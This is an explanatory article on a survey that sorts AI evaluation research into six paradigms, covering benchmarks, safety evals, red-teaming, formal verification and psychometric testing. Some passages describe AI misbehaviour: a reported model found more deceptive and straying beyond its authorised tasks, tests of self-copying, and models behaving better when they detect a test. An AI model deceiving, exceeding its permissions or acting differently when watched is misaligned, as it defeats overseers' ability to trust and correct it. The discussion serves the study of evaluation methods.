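# "Paradigms of AI Evaluation": six ways of evaluating AI systems and the case for combining them

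## What an evaluation paradigm is, and how the authors found six

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, where they fail and what happens when people use them. Since the 1980s the standard approach has been to give many programs the same problems and rank the programs by score. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, brought in people who use other methods and also call their work evaluation. Security specialists attack a model to see what they can make it do. Psychologists adapt tests written for humans, and social scientists run trials in which some people work with the model and others work without it. Safety engineers want to establish limits that a system will not exceed.

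*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts about 126 AI evaluation papers into six groups and argues that researchers in different groups should borrow from one another. John Burden, Marko Tešić and Lorenzo Pacchiardi work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The fourth author, José Hernández-Orallo, belongs to both that centre and VRAIN, a research institute at the Universitat Politècnica de València. They posted a preprint on 21 February 2025, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) published the paper that August in the survey track of its proceedings.

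"Paradigms of AI Evaluation" argues that evaluators have split into communities that overlook each other's work and use the same words for different things. A regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" wants to know whether a model is safe to release, while a firm that asks for one wants to know whether the model can do a particular job.

Burden and colleagues define AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. The definition covers any AI system, component of a system or algorithm, including robot football as well as chatbots, but only its behaviour and effects. The authors leave out interpretability and explainability research, which looks inside a system to learn how it works, although they accept that such knowledge may help predict what the system does. They also leave out purely theoretical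 proposals for evaluation, techniques for making existing tests more efficient, and studies of how people react to AI or think about it. The last exclusion is hard to apply cleanly, because one of the papers they treat as typical looks at how helpful people find a language model when doing mathematics, and finding something helpful is surely a reaction to it.

"Paradigms of AI Evaluation" uses "paradigm" to mean a conceptual framework that groups studies with similar methods, goals and assumptions about how to gather evidence. This is looser than Thomas Kuhn's usage in his history of science, where one paradigm governs a field until another replaces it. The six paradigms exist side by side, and a single paper can belong to two. The authors present them as their own attempt at a classification and say that the categories are neither rigid nor universally agreed.

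### The eleven dimensions

To compare papers that seem to have little in common, the authors described each one by eleven features, which they call dimensions. Each dimension has a fixed set of values, and a paper can have more than one value on a dimension. The dimensions are easier to follow with an invented example, in which several groups want to test a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines.

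Three dimensions concern the goal of the test.

- *Indicator* is the property under test: performance, fairness, safety, robustness and reliability, cost, or some other feature of behaviour such as a preference. Counting the chatbot's correct answers measures performance, and counting its dangerous ones measures safety.
- *Distribution summary* is the way an evaluator boils many results down. Average accuracy over 500 questions is an aggregate, and the single most harmful answer is an extreme. A curve of accuracy against the number of drugs in the question is what the authors call a functional summary. Someone who simply reads the transcripts and describes the failures is doing manual inspection.
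- *Subject* is the thing under test, which may be a whole system, a component or an algorithm. The chatbot is a system, and the part of it that looks up drug names is a component.

Five concern method.

- *Measurement* separates observations from constructs, which are properties that nobody can observe directly and that an evaluator infers from behaviour. "It got 87% of the questions right" is an observation. "It is poor at arithmetic" is a claim about a construct.
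- *Task origin* is where the questions come from: live use by patients (operation), a sample of last year's queries to a pharmacy (sample), or questions that someone wrote for the test (design).
- *Protocol* is how the test unfolds. Every chatbot may face the same fixed list, or a program may generate fresh questions for each one. The test may also be adaptive, with harder questions after correct answers, or interactive, with a pharmacist who types follow-up questions and presses on weak points.
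- *Reference* is the standard for judging answers. The correct dose is an objective reference, a marking scheme is a rubric, and patients' satisfaction is subjective. Some tests have no reference at all.
- *Task mode* is identification if the chatbot picks one of four options, and generation if it writes its own reply.

The last three concern what the authors call culture.

- *Evaluators* are researchers, deployers or regulators: a university group, the company selling the chatbot, or a medicines agency.
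- *Motivation* is comparison, understanding or assurance. One tester wants to choose between two chatbots, another wants to know why the chatbot confuses two drugs, and a third wants a ceiling on the rate of dangerous answers.
- *Discipline* is the testers' field, such as AI, psychology, security or economics.

The authors define culture as the people involved in evaluation together with their norms, interests and terminology. Their three labels cover the people and some of the interests but miss most of the rest. No dimension records what a community accepts as proof, where its members publish, whom they cite or what they mean by a word like "capability". This gap matters because the complaint about isolation concerns these things, and you can't tell from two groups' labels whether they read or cite each other's work.

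The evaluator label depends more on the purpose of the work than on the employer, so an employee of an AI company who tests a model for scientific understanding counts as a researcher. Regulators are one of the label's three permitted values, but they do not appear in the typical profile of any of the six paradigms.

### The six paradigms

For each paradigm, the authors list the values most common among its papers and name one paper as an archetype. Benchmarking compares systems on standard tasks, and its archetype is ImageNet, the image-recognition dataset that Jia Deng and colleagues published in 2009. Exploratory evaluation tests a hypothesis about how a system behaves, as Lukas Berglund and colleagues did in *The Reversal Curse* (2024). Construct-Oriented evaluation aims to infer an underlying ability, and its archetype is a 2024 study by Guinet and colleagues that applies psychological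 testing methods to language models.

Evals are safety tests. A typical example is the 2022 work by Deep Ganguli and colleagues on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. TEVV (Test, Evaluation, Verification and Validation) draws on software verification. Its typical example is a 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Real-World Impact evaluation measures what changes when people use a system, as in the 2024 mathematics study by Katherine Collins and colleagues.

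| Paradigm | Archetypal paper | Main motivation | Papers (share of sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Deng and colleagues, 2009 | Comparison | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Berglund and colleagues, 2024 | Understanding | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-Oriented | Guinet and colleagues, 2024 | Understanding | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Assurance, understanding | 13 (10%) |
| TEVV | Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Assurance | 10 (7.9%) |
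| Real-World Impact | Collins and colleagues, 2024 | Comparison | 4 (3.2%) |

The counts add up to 132, not 126, because the authors count a paper twice if it bridges two paradigms. If no paper belongs to three, six papers bridge two.

The authors used common names where they could, but "Evals" is likely to mislead. In industry the word most often means benchmark tests, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, and organisations differ in how they use it. Here, the capitalised "Evals" refers only to safety-focused evaluations.

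### How the map works

The survey opens with a figure that shows each paper as a dot coloured by its paradigm. Dots of the same colour tend to lie together, and the authors describe these groups as clusters that correspond to the paradigms.

The calculation behind the figure starts from the labels. Each paper has a set of values, and the Jaccard distance between two papers A and B is one minus the number of values they share, divided by the number of different values that either of them has:

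distance(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Papers with identical labels are at distance 0, and papers with no label in common are at distance 1. The 126 papers give 7,875 pairwise distances, and no flat drawing can preserve them all. A technique called UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) looks for a drawing that preserves them reasonably well, giving priority to keeping close neighbours close. The tightness of a clump of dots is therefore much more informative than the width of the gap between two distant clumps.

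This example uses the typical profiles published in "Paradigms of AI Evaluation", but the calculation is not from the paper. The Benchmarking profile has seven values: performance, aggregate, observed, fixed, objective, researchers and comparison. The Exploratory profile has nine: performance, behaviour, aggregate, manual inspection, system, observed, design, researchers and understanding. The two profiles share four of their twelve different values (performance, aggregate, observed and researchers), so the distance between them is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. The TEVV profile has ten values and shares only two with Benchmarking, observed measurement and an objective reference. Those two profiles have fifteen different values in all, so the distance is 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87.

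The same calculation puts Exploratory evaluation exactly as far from Construct-Oriented evaluation as from Benchmarking, again four values out of twelve, even though Exploratory and Construct-Oriented researchers both want to understand a system and Benchmarking researchers want to rank it. The distances are equal because the Jaccard distance gives every label the same weight. Sharing a common label, such as coming from researchers, brings two papers as close together as sharing a rare and informative one. Distances between real papers will also differ from those between these profiles, which leave out any dimension that the authors found uninformative for a given paradigm.

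### How much the map proves

The first difficulty is that Burden and colleagues chose their papers for variety rather than at random, favouring the last five years and adding some older works that people still use. That is a sensible way to discover what kinds of evaluation exist, but it doesn't reliably show how common each kind is, so the 57% for Benchmarking describes only the papers they chose.

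The direction of the error is unclear. The authors suspect that they included too many benchmarks because of the current interest in LLMs, but a search for variety should overrepresent the rare kinds of evaluation. If so, finding only four Real-World Impact papers is weak evidence that such work is scarce, at least in the literature they searched. Social scientists may well publish their trials elsewhere.

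By comparison, *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a systematic review, with 29 expert reviewers, of 445 LLM benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. Its counts can describe a definite population, though a much narrower one, since it contains only benchmarks.

On selection bias, the authors reply that they have long experience across different areas of evaluation and deliberately sought out works unlike one another. They think this reduced the bias as far as was reasonable. Their reply addresses the worry that they missed a whole type of evaluation, but not the worry that their sample has the types in the wrong proportions.

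The clusters raise a more serious problem. The same four people chose the dimensions, labelled the papers and assigned the paradigms, and they used the dimensions to define the paradigms. The authors say that Exploratory work differs from Benchmarking chiefly in its aim of understanding a system's cognitive processes. Someone who has already decided that a paper is Exploratory will naturally enter "understanding" under motivation, which moves the paper's dot towards the other Exploratory dots. So the figure shows that the authors applied their scheme fairly consistently, but it can't show that other people would have found the same six groups, or six groups at all. The authors name no clustering algorithm and give no measure of how well the groups separate, and they seem to have judged the match between clusters and paradigms by eye.

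The paradigms could still be right despite this, but the support for them has to come from elsewhere, mainly from whether they help people understand actual evaluations. A stricter test would be easy to design. Raters who have never heard of the six paradigms would fill in the dimensions for each paper, and researchers would then check whether an algorithm recovers the groups from those ratings. Burden and colleagues have put their annotated list of papers online, so other people could try this.

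They also don't report how often two people, working separately, would give a paper the same labels. Such figures are fairly common in related work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of how developers and outsiders report on social effects, used 16 volunteer labellers and had pairs of them independently label a random part of the material. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.75 for reports published at a model's release and 0.83 for later ones.

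Burden and colleagues concede that raters can disagree about both the dimensions and the paradigms. They had trouble separating aggregates from functional summaries, because a table of average scores broken down by type of task is close to a crude model of how performance depends on the task. Task mode did not help them tell paradigms apart. They accept that more dimensions might reveal sub-paradigms, but say they stopped at a practical level of detail. They also left out matters such as data consent and the treatment of data workers, because few papers report on them.

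### Schemes that describe without grouping

An earlier project gives some idea of where raters would disagree. In *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*, Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) described 23 benchmarks, competitions and datasets by 18 "facets", without sorting them into schools. They grouped the facets under three headings from the professional standards for psychological tests: validity (does it measure the right thing?), consistency (does it measure it reliably?) and fairness (does it treat all test-takers equally?). Four students of AI and related subjects independently rated the first 13 instruments, and two rated each of the remaining ten. They could then discuss their ratings but did not have to agree.

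The raters nearly always agreed on seven facets but often disagreed on six others. One of those six is whether an instrument measures performance on a task or an underlying capability. Even after discussion, all the raters agreed on this for only 9 of the 23 instruments. Cohn and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to subjectivity, since recognising objects in pictures can be seen as either a task or a visual capability, and partly to designers who don't make clear what they mean to measure.

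This is very close to the distinction between observations and constructs that underlies the Construct-Oriented paradigm. The later survey's question is easier, because a reader can often tell whether a paper explicitly models a hidden ability by looking for the model. Still, this was the dimension that most needed a published agreement figure.

Agreement on the other facets also needs careful interpretation. The raters almost always agreed that an instrument's purpose was research, but nearly every instrument had that purpose, so they had little to disagree about. The same would apply to several of the eleven dimensions, such as subject, which is typically "system" in five of the six paradigms.

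Bordes, Ross and colleagues, all at Meta, had a more practical aim. In December 2025 they published *Eval Factsheets*, a questionnaire of 27 questions for people to fill in about an evaluation, much as a manufacturer fills in a data sheet. The questions cover five dimensions: context (who made the evaluation, when and why), scope (what it measures), structure (what data it uses), method (how it works) and alignment (here meaning its reliability and validity).

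Bordes and colleagues work through three cases: ImageNet; HumanEval, which runs model-written code against tests; and MT-Bench, in which one language model judges the conversation of others. They call these different evaluation paradigms because the judging works differently in each. Under the six-part scheme, all three would probably count as Benchmarking, since each exists to compare systems on a standard set of tasks. How different two evaluations seem depends heavily on which features the person classifying them chose to record.

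The two descriptive schemes also record whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure. Burden and colleagues deliberately left validity and consistency out of their 2025 survey, reasoning that both matter in every paradigm and so cannot distinguish one from another. That is reasonable for a classification, but it means that a paper's place among the six paradigms doesn't show whether its evaluation is any good.

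## Benchmarking, Evals and TEVV: comparing systems and seeking assurance

Benchmarking suits a firm that is choosing between two chatbots and wants to know which is better. A firm about to release a chatbot also wants to know that it won't do serious harm. Evals and TEVV both serve the release decision, but in nearly opposite ways.

### Benchmarking

To build a benchmark, researchers collect a set of problems, attach a correct answer to each and fix a scoring rule. They usually split the problems into a training set, which developers may use as they like, and a test set used only for scoring. They then run every system on the same test, average each system's results and rank the systems. The idea, according to Burden and colleagues, is that under constant test conditions any difference in scores must come from the systems.

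ImageNet is the most successful example of benchmarking. Deng and colleagues took nouns from a lexical database, gathered candidate pictures from the web and paid crowdworkers to confirm that each picture showed the thing named. Their 2009 version held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The annual competition that grew out of it used 1,000 categories and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network got 15.3% of the test images wrong, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the "deep learning revolution".

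Anyone can rerun a public test like this, and objective answers leave little to argue about. But published test questions can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model may only be reproducing memorized answers. Overfitting can happen even without contamination, because developers keep whatever changes raise the score, and after some years the whole field has selected methods that suit one particular test.

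Burden and colleagues also point out that a score describes performance only on the kind of questions in the test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) took this objection further in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compare benchmarks of "language understanding" to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but object to claims that they measure a general ability, because each benchmark is a finite set of questions that particular people wrote for particular purposes.

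Models do significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination. They recommend holding some questions back and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep the test out of their training data. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they doubt that its scores measure logical reasoning.

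### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

GSM8K does better than most benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review. They selected the 445 benchmarks from 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, using keyword search, automatic screening and then human reading. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others can't tell whether a two-point lead is luck.

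The questions also often came from data that happened to be available, entirely in 12.3% of the papers and partly in another 27%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some influential ones.

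A more basic limit is that a benchmark may be valid even if no one has argued that it is. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight because of saturated scores or formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. They took their reasoning from psychology, where two tests of the same property should rank test-takers similarly and tests of different properties should agree less.

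Capability benchmarks passed half of this check. Reasoning tests agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with knowledge tests, so the two kinds of test don't seem to measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks did worse. Rankings on tests that share a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", were often weakly correlated, and some pairs were negatively correlated. A benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another model, predicted its similarity to other benchmarks better than the property it was supposed to measure did.

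BBQ, a test of social bias, is the most worrying case because companies often report its accuracy score as their only bias result when they release a model. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy match their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

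Some safety tests came out well. Models that score well on tests of over-refusal, which are meant to catch models that turn down harmless requests, tend to score badly on tests of refusing harmful ones, as one would hope. Desai and colleagues caution that the weak correlations may arise because "bias" covers several unrelated things, each of which deserves its own test. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make all capability tests look alike even if they measure somewhat different skills.

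### Hardt's defence of rankings

In his new book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concedes nearly all the standard criticisms but still defends benchmarks. In his view, as Quanta Magazine summed it up in October 2026, they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

His main evidence is that models rank in much the same order on different image datasets, even though a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, ImageNet helped the field because it reliably showed which of two designs was better,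 regardless of what the accuracy percentages meant.

Language models have made this defence harder to sustain. Each developer trains on different data, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. This seems right for someone who wants to know which model has more potential, but it's less useful to a customer, who will use the model as sold.

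Hardt offers no comparable remedy for benchmarks that combine many tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks and the evaluators rank models by average position. A's positions are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A leads. The evaluators then add two models that are worse than both on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt connects this problem to voting theory, where no method of combining rankings is free of such defects.

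He is also pessimistic about using one model to mark another's answers once the model under test is at least as good as the marker. At that point, even the best statistical correction for the marker's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. So the case that these problems are fixable is strong for unequal preparation and much weaker for the other two.

An essay from the Stanford AIMS Lab explains why Hardt and the validity critics are often arguing about different things. It calls a benchmark a compass when people use it to choose a research direction, and a certificate when they use it to show that a model has some ability. A test can rank models correctly even if its scores mean very little. This distinction settles part of the dispute, but the results from Desai and colleagues suggest that safety benchmarks can fail even as compasses. If two tests of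 bias rank the same models differently, at least one of them is a poor compass for bias in general.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 showed in 2026 how quickly developers can use up a benchmark. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%.

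The gap between those two numbers comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember from earlier moves. ARC Prize's report on an earlier model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes the two versions. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the adapted one preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The amount of reasoning also affected its score, which was only 38.6% with the standard harness at a medium reasoning setting.

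OpenAI had already seen the effect that summer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

This challenges the premise that constant conditions isolate the system. The standard harness is the same for everyone, but it may suit models that work well from notes and handicap models that depend on their earlier reasoning. An adapted harness shows what a model can do in favourable conditions, but it gives different companies different tests. It is hard to call either harness neutral, so a ranking needs a description of the setup.

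A benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best systems once they all score close to 100%. Measures other than the success rate can postpone this a little. For example, ARC Prize also counts moves, and found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize still expects to replace each version of ARC-AGI as AI improves.

### Evals

Burden and colleagues use "Evals" only for safety tests, but an engineer may well call a run of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark "an eval". Anyone who reads that a model "passed its evals" therefore needs to check whether they were safety tests before treating the result as evidence of safety.

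Red-teaming, the most common Evals method, begins with a description of the harms that matter. Testers then talk to the model and change their approach as they learn what works. Someone judges whether the replies were harmful, the developers use the successful attacks to retrain the model, and the testers try again. In other Evals, testers give a model a dangerous task, such as copying itself to another computer, and record how far it gets.

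The 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still typical. Crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model
- the same model with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless
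- a model with a filter, which generated 16 replies and kept the two that a second model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of replies steer the training.

At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated how successful the attack had been. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three versions showed no clear trend with size. The filtered models were the hardest to attack overall, but often because they gave evasive answers.

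This study is a slightly odd archetype of Evals because its main finding is a comparison of average attack success across twelve models, which is close to a benchmark result. The collection of attacks belongs most clearly to Evals, since each successful attack exposes a specific fault that a developer can try to correct.

One serious failure can stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

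A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose testers sample 10,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and find no harmful replies. By a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.03%, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could produce 30,000 harmful ones daily. Red-teaming can't provide even this bound, because its attacks are not a random sample. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's reply, so one failed attack is little evidence that the next will fail.

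The result also depends on the testers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists their expertise among the human factors that are hard to standardise and that make safety evaluations hard to compare. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest a similar problem with test settings. If two settings can triple a puzzle score, a test of dangerous capabilities run with the wrong settings could miss most of what a model can do. That mistake is more serious in a safety test, where it produces false reassurance, than on a benchmark, where it slightly hurts the developer's reputation.

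Test awareness is a worse problem, because running more of the same tests doesn't help. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a million test conversations without a failure show only how it behaves when tested, and the 3/n rule no longer applies to its behaviour in use. Evaluators can help by making tests more realistic and by monitoring the model after release, though monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened.

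### TEVV

Engineers who work on brakes or aircraft software try to make them fail, but they usually also write down what the system must never do and the conditions in which it will operate. They then try to prove that it stays within those limits, or at least to quantify the worst case. TEVV applies this approach to AI, mostly to self-driving cars and reinforcement learning.

The survey's archetype, the 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, concerns "probabilistic logic shields". A learning agent normally assigns each possible action a probability and picks at random accordingly. The shield adjusts those probabilities. It uses logical rules, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle is unsafe", together with the agent's uncertain estimate of whether there is an obstacle, to calculate the chance that each action is safe. It then multiplies and rescales:

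new probability of an action = (old probability × chance that the action is safe) / (sum of these products over all actions)

Suppose a car would accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4, and accelerating has a 0.2 chance of being safe while braking has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.12 and 0.36, which add up to 0.48. Dividing each product by 0.48 gives new probabilities of 0.25 for accelerating and 0.75 for braking. The chance that the car acts safely rises from 0.48 to 0.725.

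Many earlier shields blocked any action that broke a rule, which works badly when sensors are unreliable. A probabilistic shield can account for this uncertainty, and because its formula is smooth, the agent can keep learning through it. In Pac-Man-style games and a car-racing simulation, Yang and colleagues' agents were safer and more successful than agents with rival shields.

The formula guarantees only that the overall chance of a safe action won't fall. It does this by always moving probability towards the safer options, but it doesn't set a minimum chance of safety. If accelerating and braking each had a 0.2 chance of being safe, the shield would change nothing and the car would still act safely only one time in five. The guarantee also assumes that the rules are right and that the estimates of obstacles are accurate.

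It is also doubtful that Yang and colleagues' work counts as evaluation. They designed a safer agent and tested it by comparing it with other agents on standard tasks, as in Benchmarking. A fair defence of including such work in TEVV is that the shield estimates the safety of every action while the agent is running, and that engineers in this tradition don't separate checking a system from building it. But this defence fits poorly with the survey's definition of evaluation as measuring and anticipating behaviour. A paper that put a bound on the failure rate of an existing system would have been a clearer archetype.

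Burden and colleagues regard formal guarantees as the great strength of TEVV, and the need to understand the system in depth as its main weakness. That understanding is often missing for general-purpose models. The property to be proved can also be hard to define. "Stay at least two metres from the car in front" translates easily into mathematics, but nobody has a comparable definition of "don't give harmful advice". The range of inputs is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^500 prompts of just 100 fragments. Narrower guarantees are more realistic. An engineer who doesn't understand the model can still make sure that an AI agent has no means of deleting files outside one folder, but this doesn't limit what the agent writes.

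Evals and TEVV therefore fail in different ways, even when both aim at assurance. An Eval looks for at least one input that makes the system misbehave. A red team that makes a self-driving car hit a pedestrian has proved that the car is unsafe, but testers may never try an input that exposes a failure. TEVV tries to show that no input within a stated range will make the system misbehave, or that failures stay below some rate, but the system may face conditions outside that range in the real world. For example, a proof that the car always stops in time on dry roads doesn't show that it will do so on ice.

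## Construct-Oriented, Exploratory and Real-World Impact evaluation: explaining behaviour and measuring effects on people

Suppose the medicines chatbot answers 87% of patients' questions correctly and red-teaming has found no serious failures. Its developers may still not know why it gets the other 13% wrong, or whether patients who use it take their medicines more safely. Construct-Oriented and Exploratory researchers try to explain a system's successes and failures, while Real-World Impact researchers measure how it affects the people who use it.

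### Inferring ability from answers

A Construct-Oriented evaluation starts from a construct, or hidden property, such as skill at arithmetic. The researchers design tasks that depend on it, hold other influences as constant as they can, and fit a mathematical model that links it to the answers. Item response theory, which exam boards and psychologists use widely, is a family of such models. Its two-parameter version is:

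chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

For example, a language model with an ability (θ) of 1 might answer two questions with a discrimination (a) of 1.5. For the easy question, with a difficulty (b) of −1, a × (θ − b) is 3, and the chance of a correct answer is about 95%. For the hard question, with a difficulty of 2, a × (θ − b) is −1.5, and the chance is about 18%. If both questions had a discrimination of only 0.5, the chances would be about 73% and 38%, so the answers would be a poorer guide to ability.

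In practice, researchers see only the answers and have to estimate the model's ability from them. Suppose the model gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong. An ability of 1 gives that result a probability of 78% (0.95 × 0.82). An ability of −1 gives it 49% and an ability of 3 gives it 18%, so 1 is the best estimate of the three. Software does this for a whole exam, and can estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question at the same time.

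This is most useful when test-takers face different questions, because a score of 60% on a hard exam indicates more ability than 60% on an easy one. The benefit is smaller when everyone takes the same exam. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, argue that getting two hard questions right implies more proficiency than getting one easy and one hard question right. Under the two-parameter formula, that holds only if the second hard question also discriminates better than the easy one. If all the questions discriminate equally well, the ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers.

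### The wrong description of an archetype

Burden and colleagues use *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* (Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues, 2024) as their Construct-Oriented archetype, but mistakenly describe it as a study that infers how well LLMs can solve 8th-grade mathematics tests. Guinet and colleagues tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model. The documents were troubleshooting guides for Amazon's cloud service, research abstracts, questions from the StackExchange forums and company filings to the US financial regulator. The mathematics description fits Fang and colleagues' study, so Burden and colleagues probably mixed up two references.

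Guinet and colleagues at Amazon had a language model write a multiple-choice exam from each collection. They tested 45 systems, one for each combination of five search methods, three language models and zero, one or two worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, they also ran the models with no documents and with the exact document behind each question. Their version of the formula has a third parameter for lucky guesses, and it treats a system's ability as the sum of contributions from the language model, the search method and the worked examples.

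The split shows which component is worth improving. On the company filings, going from no documents to the best search method added 1.51 to ability, while going from the smallest language model to the largest added only 0.66. On the cloud guides, the same change in search method added only 0.43, while the change in model added 1.38.

But in the accuracy figures, the better language model varies with the search method, and a simple sum implies that it shouldn't. On StackExchange questions, the smallest model scored 48.6% without documents and the largest 38.2%, but with one of the search methods the largest led by 75.7% to 72.2%. Either the reversal is noise or the components interact in a way the sum leaves out.

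The study is also an odd archetype, because Guinet and colleagues mainly wanted to help engineers choose components, which is closer to the aim of Benchmarking. Their "ability" measure also summarises success on one exam and isn't based on any theory of how the system thinks.

### Whether human constructs fit AI systems

Fang and colleagues measured proficiency in 8th-grade mathematics, a property defined outside AI. They gave GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision 88 questions from TIMSS 2011, an international test with results for 56 countries and regions and about 4,000 students in each. GPT-4V did better than the average student in all of them. Its lead over South Korea, the runner-up, was statistically clear in the percentage of correct answers, but the two confidence intervals overlapped for estimated ability because the method of estimating it accounts for more sources of uncertainty.

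The difficulty values in this comparison came from teenagers' answers. If a model solves the hard algebra problems but misreads an easy bar chart, a single position on the teenagers' scale describes it badly. Burden and colleagues regard this reliance on human psychology as a main limitation of the paradigm, along with the expertise needed to build the tests. Fang and colleagues accept that a test validated only on humans may not be valid for LLMs, but argue that it is still better than a benchmark nobody has validated.

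That reply is reasonable for comparing a model with people, since the test at least works for people, but it is weaker for explaining what a model can do. Desai and colleagues could not separate reasoning tests from knowledge tests, which suggests that a familiar human distinction may not carry over to models. Researchers can check whether a test suits a model by seeing whether the model fails the questions that people find hard. They can also estimate difficulty from AI systems' own answers, as Guinet and colleagues did, but that study used 45 systems built on three language models, which is a small and closely related population.

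### Testing a hypothesis: the Reversal Curse

Exploratory researchers start from a hunch about how a system behaves, often after someone has noticed an odd failure. They design tasks to isolate the behaviour and rule out other explanations. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis that a language model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

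They invented celebrities, so that the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data, and trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about these people. The name always came first for some of them, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for others. There were 30 facts of each kind, with 30 paraphrases of each fact.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
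|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

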